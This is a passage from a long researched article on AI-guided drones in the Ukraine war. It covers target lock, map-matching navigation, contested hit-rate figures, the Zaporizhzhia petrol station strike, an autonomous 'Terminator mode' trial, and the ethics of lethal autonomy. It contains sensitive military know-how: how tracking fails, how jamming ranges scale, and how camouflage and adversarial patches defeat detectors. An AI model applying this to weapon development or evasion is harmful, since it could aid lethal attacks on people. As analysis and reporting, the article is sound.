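The last row is the remainder, assuming no flight belongs in two rows. It would include flights in which the battery died or the pilot hit a tree or power line. One team's record can't represent the whole front, and two circumstances affected this team's results. Commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where the team was almost certain to meet jammers, which raised its losses. A mortar or another drone had also already hit most of the targets, so many were probably standing still.

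### A cable or a computer

A drone can escape radio jamming by sending its signals through a cable or by flying the last part of its route without them. Fibre-optic drones unwind a thin glass cable as they fly, and jammers can't disrupt the light inside it. Their crews also don't have to wait for a free radio frequency, which sometimes took Jajcay's team half an hour. The battery lasts longer without a transmitter that uses a lot of power, so a crew can land the drone beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle.

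The cable may also tangle when a drone circles a target or doubles back, and a snag on a tree can end the flight. Several operators told Jajcay that they resisted using such drones. In mid-2025 a model with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range, and Ukraine could not obtain as many as it needed.

A guidance computer is cheaper than a cable. Makarchuk estimated $150 per drone for a simple one, and CSIS gives $50 to $100 for the module from The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company behind the TFL-1. Jajcay estimates that the materials for one ordinary FPV flight cost about $500, so the computer adds 10 to 30 percent to the price, while a cable roughly doubles it. The computer also works on most common drone frames. But once the radio link is lost, the pilot can no longer see the target or turn the drone away, which a cable allows until impact.

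### How target lock works

In target lock, a person marks an object on the video and software follows it to impact. In the example The Fourth Law showed CSIS, the pilot flies the drone by hand until a truck appears in an enlarged part of the picture, then flips a switch. A red square closes around the truck and a module takes over the flying. One program tracks the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network continually redraws the truck's outline.

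*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (NPR, 2026) describes a similar run that the drone's maker staged for reporters outside Kyiv. The target was a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot locked on and let go of the control stick, and the unarmed drone flew itself to the car. A staged demonstration is poor evidence of how often the system works in combat.

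A tracker of this general kind stores the appearance of the marked object and searches each new frame for the patch that resembles it most, starting near the object's last position. If the object appears to the right of centre, the drone turns right, and the process repeats with the next frame. A drone flying at 25 metres per second with a camera recording 30 frames a second advances about 83 centimetres between frames, so the object normally shifts only slightly in the image. The tracker doesn't need a radio or have to identify the object, and the simple system that Makarchuk priced locks onto a shape.

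The tracker has to keep updating its stored image because the truck looks larger as the drone approaches. At 30 metres it appears ten times as wide as at 300 metres. Many errors start during these updates. If smoke drifts across the truck, the tracker may store the smoke and follow that. If two trucks of the same type pass each other, it may continue with the wrong one. A sudden turn can take the truck behind a house or out of the part of the frame that the software searches.

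The drone can also fail while the tracker works. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, collected reports about the Hornet, a larger US-made drone, mostly from Russian analyses of wreckage. Some of the Hornet's automatic dives missed because the software did not account for small obstacles, or because the drone could not turn sharply enough. Operators told CSIS that automatic guidance systems reach a "reasonable impact radius", meaning they can hit a tank or trench but not necessarily the tank's weak spot.

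A well-designed tracker measures how good its best match is and reports a lost lock when the match is poor. If the link still works, the pilot can then mark the target again. Once the link is cut, the pilot can't do this, so the designer must decide in advance whether the drone breaks off, flies on, or attacks whatever matches best.

Distant targets are harder to recognise and track because they take up fewer pixels. For example, if a camera has a 60-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide (invented but ordinary figures), a six-metre truck spans 11 pixels at 300 metres and fewer than 2 at 2,000 metres. Makers therefore rely on zoom and on recognition software, which finds vehicles in the picture and suggests them to the pilot. CSIS reports that such software used to recognise targets at 300 metres and now averages 1 kilometre in combat, with 2 kilometres possible in the best conditions.

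Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false guns that can fool recognition software, and fog, snow, darkness and dense streets make the software less reliable. In 2026 Russian crews began painting trucks in black and white zebra stripes. In *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026), drone operators said they welcomed the paint and hoped the Russians would keep using it, but they didn't explain why. Stripes might confuse a program that sorts vehicles into types, but a striped truck on a brown road is easy for a person to spot and probably easy for a tracker to follow.

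### Finding the way by camera

Target lock helps a drone only once it is near its target. An FPV pilot steers the drone there by watching its video. A drone with 100 kilometres to fly usually needs to know its position, and jammers along the front also drown out satellite navigation signals. CSIS describes a strip of such jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border.

A drone without satellite signals can estimate its position from its speed, heading and flying time, but the error grows. If the wind estimate is wrong by 1 metre per second, the position estimate is 600 metres off after ten minutes. Map matching repeatedly corrects this error. The software detects lasting features in the camera image, such as road junctions, riverbanks and the edges of woods, and looks for the position at which they line up with a stored satellite image. CSIS found that Ukraine's long-range drones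 navigate this way along routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, most of them to avoid air defences.

The method fails when the ground no longer looks like the stored image. Snow hides field boundaries, floods move riverbanks, and shelling destroys the buildings and tree lines that the software relies on. New satellite images help more with destruction than with weather. Open water and bare steppe have too few features to match, and a plain of identical fields may match the stored image equally well in several places. The US company Skydio told CSIS that its camera-based navigation, which measures the drone's movement instead of matching the ground to a map, at first worked only below 30 metres because the ground seen from higher up had too little detail. Better software and more data raised the limit to 300 metres.

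A wrong match is more dangerous than no match because the drone may arrive over a road its crew had not planned for, and the target lock can then work perfectly on a vehicle there.

### What the hit rates rest on

The best-known figures on these drones come from CSIS, which reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful attacks from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The table lists them with the other figures.

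| Figure | Who gave it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30–50%, new pilots 10% | Makarchuk, in Kyiv Post | An official's statement about FPV units |
| About 80% with AI | Makarchuk, in Kyiv Post | A prediction |
| 43% | Jajcay | One team's records of flights |
| 20–30% | Jajcay | The same records, plus missions the team had to refuse |
| 10–15%, skilled pilots 30–50% | Front-line operators, in CSIS | Interviews |
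| 70–80% with AI | CSIS | The finding names no unit, period or number of flights |

CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers from Ukraine and the United States. The interviewees know the subject well, but manufacturers want to sell their modules, officers want to receive them, and impressions given in interviews are not measurements.

CSIS's description of the improvement as "three to four times" is also imprecise, because the factor depends on the baseline. Going from a hit rate of 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent is a factor of 3.5 to 4, but going from 10 percent to 70 percent is a factor of seven. Compared with the skilled pilots in the same study, who hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, the factor is between 1.4 and 2.7. A manufacturer that advertises a fourfold gain can choose pilots with a low hit rate as the baseline. CSIS also reports that units now need one or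 two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form, since a hit rate of 12 percent already means about eight drones per hit.

A fair comparison would need pilots of equal skill, similar targets and the same jamming, which the two groups may well not have had. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, out of nearly two million drones of all kinds. Units with so few would have reason to save them for good weather and visible, valuable targets. The definition of an attempt matters just as much. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, 25 fail before the pilot finds a target, the other 75 lock on, and 56 of those hit. The hit rate is about 75 percent if only locks count as attempts, but 56 percent if all launches do. Jajcay's two figures for the same team show how much the counting method can change the result.

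Jajcay's records also allow a rough check on what guidance could achieve. Of every 53 drones that reached their targets, about 10 didn't explode. If software had saved all 31 flights lost to Russian jamming, and their warheads had failed at the same rate, 25 more would have succeeded, raising the total to 68 percent. Saving the six lost to friendly jamming and stray signals as well would have raised it to 73 percent. Even if every drone had reached its target, faulty warheads would have limited the success rate to 81 percent. To reach 70 to 80 percent, that team would have needed guidance that almost never failed, and every drone would have had to get close enough to lock onto its target before losing contact. A better-equipped team might do better, since more reliable warheads would raise the maximum success rate.

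Individual engagements suggest that these drones do much better than ordinary ones where jamming is the main obstacle. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul* describes one in a village in the Kharkiv region. A Ukrainian pilot twice sent ordinary attack drones against a Russian drone team in some warehouses, and Russian jamming stopped both. A different crew then hit the building with a Bumblebee, a guided quadcopter from the American company Perennial Autonomy. The target was the same, and the jammers probably were too, so this is a better comparison than most of the published percentages, but it covers only three flights.

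Most figures from 2026 count strikes rather than hits per launch. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, recorded 41 Ukrainian strikes at medium range in January, 61 in February and 115 in March, according to Forsal.pl's *Ukraina demoluje logistykę Rosjan jak nigdy. To zasługa dronów Hornet* (2026). A unit called Omega told Okunev that it now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it once did in a week. Neither figure accounts for the number of launches, so launching more drones could explain much of the increase. Omega's deputy commander for drones credited better tactics, experienced crews, closer work with intelligence units and faster decisions as well as the new drone.

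Larger claims deserve less attention. A hit rate that starts at 10 percent can rise at most tenfold, but Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that the technology can make a force "10,000 times more effective". If half of two million drones became four times as likely to hit and the rest stayed the same, total hits would be two and a half times as high. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* calculated that guidance on a million drones would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power".

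Ukraine could measure how much guidance helps against jamming with a small randomized test. A few units could carry guidance on every drone and choose at random, before each launch, whether the pilot may use it. With 100 flights in each group, a difference between success rates of 30 and 75 percent would be clear, and the test would need only a small share of the thousands of FPV drones Ukrainian forces use each week. Until someone publishes such a test, it is reasonable to believe that guidance helps a great deal against jamming, but the evidence doesn't support a specific figure.

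### From quadcopters to Hornet

These drones took about two years to work at scale. Ukrainian developers started on them in mid-2023, according to the newsletter Trench Art. Breaking Defense reported that in early 2024, after more than four months of trials at the front, neither side's AI drones had made a measurable difference. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army was using them at scale yet, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

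Guidance came into large-scale use on small quadcopters in 2025 and spread to fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). Ukraine had received tens of thousands of Bumblebees by April 2026, according to a source close to the manufacturer cited in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). Dozens of units were using The Fourth Law's drone by October. Guided drones may still be a minority. Azhnyuk expected Ukraine to build more than seven million FPV drones in 2026, according to *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026), and it is unclear how many of them carry a guidance module.

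The Hornet, also from Perennial Autonomy, is a guided propeller drone made of moulded styrofoam, with a wingspan of 2.2 metres and an estimated price below €5,000. Ukrainian units have flown it since 2025, at first over distances of up to 50 kilometres. The following winter, soldiers of the Azov corps added satellite communications and altered the engine, and they began using the modified version in combat in January or February 2026. An Azov officer described the changes in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. By spring the drones were hitting supply vehicles 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front, and the officer claimed they could reach 250.

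The officer explained that the drones flew so far because supplies are more concentrated away from the front. Supplies move in backpacks or cars close to the front, but farther back they travel in long trucks and fuel tankers, along more road than an army can protect. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months before September 2026. That is about 110 a day.

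Sources disagree about how badly these drones hurt Russian supply. The Azov officer pointed to severe fuel shortages in Crimea, while the newsletter Events in Ukraine cites an analyst's estimate that drones hit at most 1 to 5 percent of the vehicles on key roads. Both claims could be true. If a truck faced a 3 percent risk on each trip, an army would lose nearly half of its trucks over 20 trips, and drivers might start refusing to drive much earlier.

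Jamming is also a smaller part of the defence at these distances. The Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare made up about 10 percent of the Russian effort against drones. The rest included nets, interceptor drones, and people with shotguns posted every 50 metres along critical roads. Terminal guidance gives little protection against any of these.

### What the operator decides now

Ukrainian crews say that a person still chooses the target. The Hornet's software marks possible targets in the video, and the operator picks one. In footage from Azov, according to Forsal.pl, the display shows objects the software has found in green, those selected earlier or by the operator in purple, and the one under attack in red. Okunev watched an Omega operator give a "confirm" command and place a cursor on a vehicle, and the software then stayed locked on until impact. A source close to Perennial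 Autonomy told Rozouvan that the Bumblebee is "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous".

Other accounts do not mention an operator. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them (reported in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). He may have been loosely describing the same procedure and left out the confirmation, or he may have been accurately describing what some crews do.

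The Azov officer said the Hornet can recognise a target and attack it without the operator, which lets a crew launch several drones at once. Azov's policy is that only the operator decides to strike, but the officer also said that a person "usually" takes the final decision and that the process could run without one "if necessary". The human role therefore depends on a unit's rule, not on a technical limit. A crew could drop the rule without changing any hardware, and 110 launches a day give crews a reason to do so.

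It would be hard to tell after an attack whether the drone or its operator selected the target. Shumlianskyi mentions cases in which a Hornet switched targets and attacked infantry, but an operator with a working link could have ordered that. Russian forces captured a Hornet without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. Without the software or its logs, investigators can't determine from the wreckage who selected the target.

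### No way to call off the attack

A crew flying a Bumblebee drone near Kharkiv lost its signal after locking onto a building, while the drone was descending. The drone adjusted its own heading and speed and exploded against an outer wall. The AI Incident Database carries a New York Times account of the strike, which also reports that a second drone was filming. If a civilian had walked out of the door, anyone watching that video could have seen it but could not have stopped the attack.

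A drone built to finish an attack without a signal will also finish it if the crew tries to call it off after the link is cut. While the link lasts, the pilot keeps some influence. CSIS found that the widely used VGI-9 module lets the pilot nudge the drone slightly after it has locked onto a target, which might be enough to force a miss. But the crew can't know at the time of the lock whether the link will last for the whole approach, so they can't count on being able to stop the attack afterward.

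The time between lock and impact is the distance divided by the speed:

| Speed | Lock at 300 m | Lock at 2,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h (25 m/s) | 12 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 120 km/h, the Hornet's upper cruising speed | 9 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 200 km/h, the Hornet's top speed in a dive | 5 seconds | 36 seconds |

(The Hornet itself reportedly locks at 300 to 500 metres on average, so its real times are near the left-hand column.)

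These times assume a target that stands still. For the slowest drone, a truck driving away at 50 kilometres per hour more than doubles them, to 27 seconds and three minutes. In 12 seconds a driver can brake and jump out, and a pedestrian can walk 17 metres. In 80 seconds the truck covers 1.1 kilometres. It can enter a village, stop beside a bus or join a queue of civilian cars, and soldiers on board can try to surrender. A good tracker stays on the truck throughout. Okunev reports that the Hornet keeps its lock when drivers speed up or swerve, and the same ability would let it follow the truck into the village and explode there.

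A pilot who locks onto a target from 2 kilometres away also knows less about it, because the decision comes earlier and the target appears much smaller in the image. Even with zoom, a military truck and a civilian one may look alike.

One defence of target lock is that armies have always used weapons they can't recall. A mortar shell spends about half a minute in the air, longer than a drone needs to fly 300 metres. Manual drone pilots often can't stop an attack in the final seconds either. Jajcay describes operators who expected to lose contact near the ground, so they climbed, pointed the drone at the target and let momentum carry it in. Compared with that, locking on from 300 metres gives up very little control, and the drone should land closer to the intended target.

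The defence of these drones is weaker when they stay locked on a moving target for longer. A shell lands near where the crew aimed it, so the crew can check that area for civilians before firing. A locked drone follows its target vehicle and explodes somewhere nobody has checked.

Stronger jamming will push crews to lock on from farther away, because the pilot has to lock before the link fails. The distance at which a jammer overpowers a faraway pilot's signal grows roughly with the square root of the jammer's power. Russia's small jammers protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. Quadrupling the power would extend a 300-metre radius to 600 metres, and the time the drone flies without a reliable link from 12 seconds to 24. Forcing crews to lock on from 2 kilometres would take about 44 times the power, which is a lot for a device on a truck but not for a large station fed by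 a generator.

Crews can regain some control by using a connection that is harder to jam. A fibre-optic cable gives them full control as far as the cable reaches, and a relay drone overhead gives them partial control. The Hornet's satellite link reportedly carries video until just before impact, so its crews may be able to abort attacks more often than crews of ordinary quadcopters.

Builders could also program the drone to break off if the match becomes poor, if the target leaves an area that the crew drew on the map, or if the approach takes too long. Each condition would prevent some hits. The area limit also depends on the drone knowing its position, which is doubtful under jamming, while a time limit requires only a clock. At 25 metres per second, a 20-second limit would allow locks on stationary targets from up to 500 metres away. That would cover the 400 to 500 metres that the TFL-1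 module flies by itself, but rule out the 80-second approach from 2 kilometres.

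## The petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators believe that people sent it to a petrol station and left the software on board to find a target there. With target lock, by contrast, a pilot marks the object that the drone will hit.

Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia since the morning, and one strike had injured three people, according to Цензор.НЕТ's *РФ від ранку атакує АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). In the evening, about six more drones arrived in a group. One was a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane. It swooped towards a station, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The claim that software had guided the drone became public in August,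 in Kramer's New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026).

Accounts differ on where the drone hit, which bears on whether it reached its target. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), which carried the regional administration's first report, placed the explosion on the station's grounds and reported two dead, nine wounded and several damaged cars. Kramer wrote that the drone hit a wall on its way to the station, and The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, wrote that it had failed to get around a nearby building. A wall at the edge of the forecourt would fit all three accounts.

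### What the wreckage supports

The investigators' case combines findings from several wrecks, and it isn't always clear which finding came from which drone. Kramer wrote that debris from this and other attacks contained small computers, while The Insider mentions them only in the wreckage of other drones. Officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode. The Russian news site Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article.

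The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the six was transmitting. This practically rules out a pilot on a radio link, but not one on a fibre-optic cable, although none of the accounts mentions a cable or a spool. The same evidence would also fit older models that fly to stored coordinates without a pilot.

The drones carried video cameras, but the pictures never left the drones, so they were probably meant for onboard software rather than a pilot. This makes it less likely that the drones simply flew to set coordinates, although the software may have used the pictures only for navigation.

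The computer was a Jetson Orin, a small module that the US chip company Nvidia sells for robots and other machines that process video. It is powerful enough to recognise objects during flight, but it can also run navigation software alone, so finding one in a drone does not prove that the drone recognised objects.

Ukrainian officials said the module was unencrypted and held images of terrain. Such images support map matching, which Ukraine's long-range drones also use. If the images covered the approach to this petrol station, they would also confirm that people had chosen it as the target.

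The code is the only direct evidence that software was supposed to pick the object. Officials said the code showed which kinds of target the developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A list of object names would show only what the software can recognise, so an investigator would also have to find the instructions that steer the drone towards a tank once it is recognised. It is also possible that the operators loaded a picture of the tanks at this station, in which case people chose the exact object and the software only matched it to the picture.

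Sources outside Ukraine have confirmed little of this account. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed a Jetson Orin. Information about the stored images, the code, the radio silence and the link to the fatal drone comes only from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked on the case. They named propane tanks only as the most likely target.

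The drone very likely had no pilot, and software was probably meant to select its target. A government at war has an interest in telling such a story, but a drone with a camera, a computer and no antenna is hard to explain otherwise. Outside specialists could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty by running the recovered software on pictures of petrol stations and recording what it marks.

### A computer for a few hundred dollars

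Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. There may have been earlier ones. In April, Bondar (2026) had already concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, and had kept using it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian analysts who took apart intercepted V2Us found a capable computer but none of the parts an operator would need to control the aircraft. V2Us also appeared to select their own targets and to fly in groups, using visual markings to coordinate.

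The Molniya could make the same technology far more common. Bondar found that civilian engineers and volunteers first built it in garages, and that the Russian state later paid for mass production. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said the day after the strike that Russia had begun to use AI on ordinary Molniyas on every front. He added that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). Even if only one in a hundred carried a guidance computer, that would be 300 a month.

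Jetson modules cost a few hundred dollars and are found in many Russian weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence has found one in an upgraded Shahed, a larger attack drone, as UNITED24 Media reported, and another in the S-71M cruise missile. Nvidia's factory markings date the missile's module to March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted exports to Russia. Another drone, the MS001, carries a version that performs 67 trillion operations per second, according to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A small object-recognition program needs roughly 10 billion operations per picture, so at 30 pictures a second it would in theory use less than 1 percent of that module's capacity.

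Nvidia called the Jetson Orin a consumer-grade product for students, developers and start-ups. It doesn't sell the module in Russia, but resellers offer it widely, and the company said it cannot track each device after sale. Bondar counted 705 parts useful for AI in Russian drones, more than half of them from companies based in the United States and less than 9 percent from Chinese companies. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. These figures are compatible because Bondar sorted parts by where the manufacturer is based, while the authorities looked at the route the components took.

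Export controls can make these modules more expensive and slower to obtain, but they can't distinguish a module meant for a student's robot from one meant for a drone, because the hardware is identical. The software turns the module into part of a weapon, and Russia can copy that software for free.

### Who chose the target

If the Ukrainian account is right, people and software divided the decisions like this:

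| Decision | Made by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack petrol stations | Russian commanders | A campaign across several regions |
| Send this drone to this station | Its operators | Ukrainian officials |
| Look for propane tanks | Developers or operators | The code, as officials describe it |
| Pick one object at the station | Software | Inferred from the code and the computer |
| Steer past the buildings | Software | No link to a pilot |

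The last human decision was the launch. After that nobody could see who was at the station or call off the attack.

The software's choice of object probably did not cause the three deaths. The drone hit a wall, which its developers almost certainly had not trained it to find. The choice could be to blame if the software mistook something near the wall for a tank, or picked a tank with a building in front of it, but nobody has published evidence for either.

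Poor navigation better explains why these particular people died. A pilot with a working video link might well have steered round the building. But the drone would then have exploded beside a propane tank, at a station with people and cars on the forecourt. The same would have happened if the software had worked as intended, and more people might have died.

The order to attack the station explains the deaths best, because an explosion at a working petrol station endangers everyone there, whichever object the drone hits. The order was also part of a pattern of Russian attacks on Ukrainian petrol stations. The Center for Information Resilience, a non-profit that investigates war crimes, recorded 66 of them in June 2026, up from 15 in May. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026) describes a 3 July attack in which a 200-kilogram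 Geran drone hit a station in Pyriatyn and injured six people. Nothing in that account suggests that the Geran could recognise a pump or a tank.

Viktor Kevliuk, a defence expert, told The Kyiv Independent that the campaign is aimed mainly at civilians, by disrupting daily life and fuel supplies near the front. He also said that Ukrainian troops rely heavily on commercial stations to fuel light vehicles and generators. Ukraine has attacked stations in Russia, including 19 in the Belgorod region over five days in late July, according to Russian media. A station that fuels an army may have some military value, but an attacker still has to weigh that value against the harm to people queuing there.

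A pilot would not have guaranteed restraint either. On 5 July RegioNews reported that Russian forces had deliberately flown an FPV drone into a car carrying civilians. But in Zaporizhzhia the software removed the possibility that somebody would see Bubynets running and turn the drone away. It also made the order easier to carry out. Both armies hunt drone pilots, and jammers cut the pilots' links to their drones, so a drone that needs neither a pilot nor a link lets commanders attack more stations at less risk to their own side.

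### What an object detector reports

An object detector is a program that finds things in a picture. Its developers show it thousands of examples with the objects marked, and it adjusts itself until its own marks resemble theirs. For each object it then finds in a new picture, it gives a position, a label and a score between 0 and 1. For one frame of video above a petrol station, the complete result might be (these figures are invented):

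| Label | Score | Position in the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Propane tank | 0.91 | Left |
| Fuel pump | 0.84 | Centre |
| Propane tank | 0.38 | Far right |

A second, much simpler program acts on this list. It might ignore everything with a score below 0.5 and steer towards the best remaining tank.

No people appear in the table, even if six are standing on the forecourt. A detector reports only the classes its developers gave it, and if "person" is not one of them, it treats a woman beside the tank as background. If developers add the class, the table might include a person with a score of 0.88, but the drone would still attack unless someone had also written a rule to stop it. The label would not distinguish a soldier from a child, and the detector would still miss people inside a car or behind a wall.

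A score of 0.91 can be read as a 91 percent chance that the object is a propane tank only if testers have checked that the scores match the real rate of errors. A water tank of the same shape may score just as high. Lowering the limit of 0.5 would find more of the propane tanks but also produce more false detections.

Small error rates add up in video. A detector that makes one false report in every 1,000 frames produces nearly two a minute at 30 frames per second. Developers can remove most momentary errors by requiring an object to appear in several frames in a row, but this doesn't help with the water tank, which looks like a propane tank in every frame.

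The drone software's behaviour depends heavily on its training examples. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the Zaporizhzhia drone as a tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Simulated scenes contain only what their builders put in. If the simulated stations stood on open ground, the software would not have been trained on scenes with buildings in the way, though nobody has shown that this caused the crash.

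### Covers, paint and concrete

Station owners in Zaporizhzhia have hung plastic covers at different angles around their gas tanks to mislead the drones' cameras, according to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*. The covers break up the rounded outline that a detector probably relies on, but there is no public test of whether they work. Local air defence officials say the drones also aim at pumps, so hiding the tanks may lead a drone to target a pump instead, where customers stand.

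The zebra stripes on Russian trucks use a related idea. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) quotes the laboratory's director, Todd Humphreys, who explained that the paint makes vehicles look unlike anything in the detector's training pictures. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, because the drone's developers collect thousands of pictures of striped trucks and retrain the detector. The army then paints a new pattern, and the process repeats.

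Researchers have also computed which changes to a picture most lower a particular detector's score, then printed the result as a patch or a sheet. In laboratories, a patch that looks meaningless to people can keep the detector from recognizing an object. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the think tank RAND, concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to military systems than academic work implies. The attacker usually needs detailed knowledge of the detector and a way to place the pattern where the camera will see it. Ordinary camouflage or decoys are often cheaper and work better.

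The Zaporizhzhia case weakens one of those obstacles. If Ukrainian specialists really can read the software on a captured module, they have knowledge that an attacker normally lacks. They could photograph a tank under various covers, run the pictures through the detector and pick the cover that gave the lowest detection score. Russia could respond by encrypting the next modules or retraining the detector, and the Ukrainians would not know that their covers had stopped working until a drone found a tank.

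Concrete protection doesn't depend on the detector and also works against drones with pilots, but Ukraine has thousands of stations to protect. Some owners have removed their liquefied gas tanks or cased them in concrete, and have built shelters for staff and customers. The regional authorities have designed a standard protective structure for stations near the front and say these structures proved effective in an attack on one station in the city, according to Ukrainian News' *Gas stations near front lines in Zaporizhzhia Region will be protected*.

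### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

Two months before the New York Times article, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a trial that went further. He told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions around Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. In what the developers called "Terminator mode", the drones flew to a set area, searched it with AI and attacked whatever they found.

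"We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The crews had no link to the drones and received no video. They later sent piloted drones to the area and concluded from their video that the trial had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed one truck. Nobody has released footage of the attacks, according to 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a Ukrainian account of the interview.

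This evidence is weak because, although a later flight can find bodies and a burnt truck, other weapons may have been responsible for both on a heavily contested front. The reported results amount to about three targets for ten drones. The other drones may have hit the same truck, missed, crashed or struck something the later flight did not find. Nobody could check whether the soldiers were wounded or trying to surrender, in which case the laws of war would have protected them.

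The trial also left much more of the choice of target to software than the Zaporizhzhia strike did. At the petrol station, people had picked a place a few dozen metres across and, apparently, a type of object. Near Chasiv Yar, they picked only an area and accepted strikes on anything in it that the software classified as a target. This is fairly safe for civilians if the area is empty or holds only enemy soldiers, but somebody has to know that no civilians are there, and none can enter until the last drone is down.

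Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the trial. Officially, Ukraine has no drones that select and attack targets by themselves, and its military says it follows the laws of war. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st unmanned systems regiment told journalists that "we" do not use such fully autonomous systems.

Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits AI during the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that would ban target lock, which Ukrainian units use every day. 24 Канал more plausibly reports that software may steer but a person must make the final decision to strike. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the trial a one-off, and 24 Канал says the rule is why nobody repeated it. Kokhanovskyy now works on drones that intercept Shaheds. The rule still requires a person's confirmation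 for these interceptions, even though Shaheds have nobody on board. Asked about using such systems with full autonomy, Kokhanovskyy said, "I would very much like to."

Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had recently dismissed as defence minister, gave a different account at the end of July. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), he said that a Ukrainian drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, had been tested in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. Ukraine had not mass-produced it. Meduza adds that nobody has reported deaths from these strikes.

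Fedorov's statement is hard to reconcile with the rule. Ukraine may exempt trials, or it may count the launch as the final decision, in which case the Zaporizhzhia drone would have met the same standard. Fedorov was in a position to know, but he had made robot warfare a political cause, and in the same interview he named this drone among the technologies he might work on if he moved to the private sector. He may therefore have overstated how advanced the tests were.

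### Are weapons that can see safer?

Some experts told Kramer that armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons. A shell or an unguided bomb stays on its path even if a school bus has stopped where it will land. A weapon with a camera can check what is there before it strikes and correct its aim, so an army may need fewer explosives to hit the same tank and do less damage to the street around it.

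Rights groups and the Red Cross reply that software can't tell a civilian from a combatant reliably enough to be trusted with the decision, and that nobody can fully predict what a trained system will do in a new situation. Small Wars Journal raises the question of who is responsible for a wrongful strike, which could be the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state. A drone without a data link may leave no video or operator's log to help a court decide.

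The comparison with shells is fair if the number of attacks stays the same, since a shell aimed at the Zaporizhzhia station would not have spared anyone. But if cheap guidance lets an army strike many small targets that it would never have used shells on, total harm to civilians can grow even as each strike becomes more precise. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a camera and a capable computer, but neither protected the people at the station. Its developers had apparently trained the detector to look for tanks.

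A safer version is technically feasible. Developers could add a class for people to the drone's detector and a rule that the drone turns away when it detects a person near the target. If the detector finds each visible person 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it would miss everyone in a group of three once in a thousand approaches. In practice it would miss them more often, because smoke or darkness can hide all three at once. The drone would also need somewhere harmless to go after turning away, and a defender who learned of the rule could protect a tank by placing mannequins near it.

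An army attacking an ammunition dump might accept those losses to spare civilians. The commanders who ordered attacks on working petrol stations had little reason to want such a rule, and a better camera or more accurate detector would not have changed that.

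## AI-assisted targeting in the US air campaign against Iran

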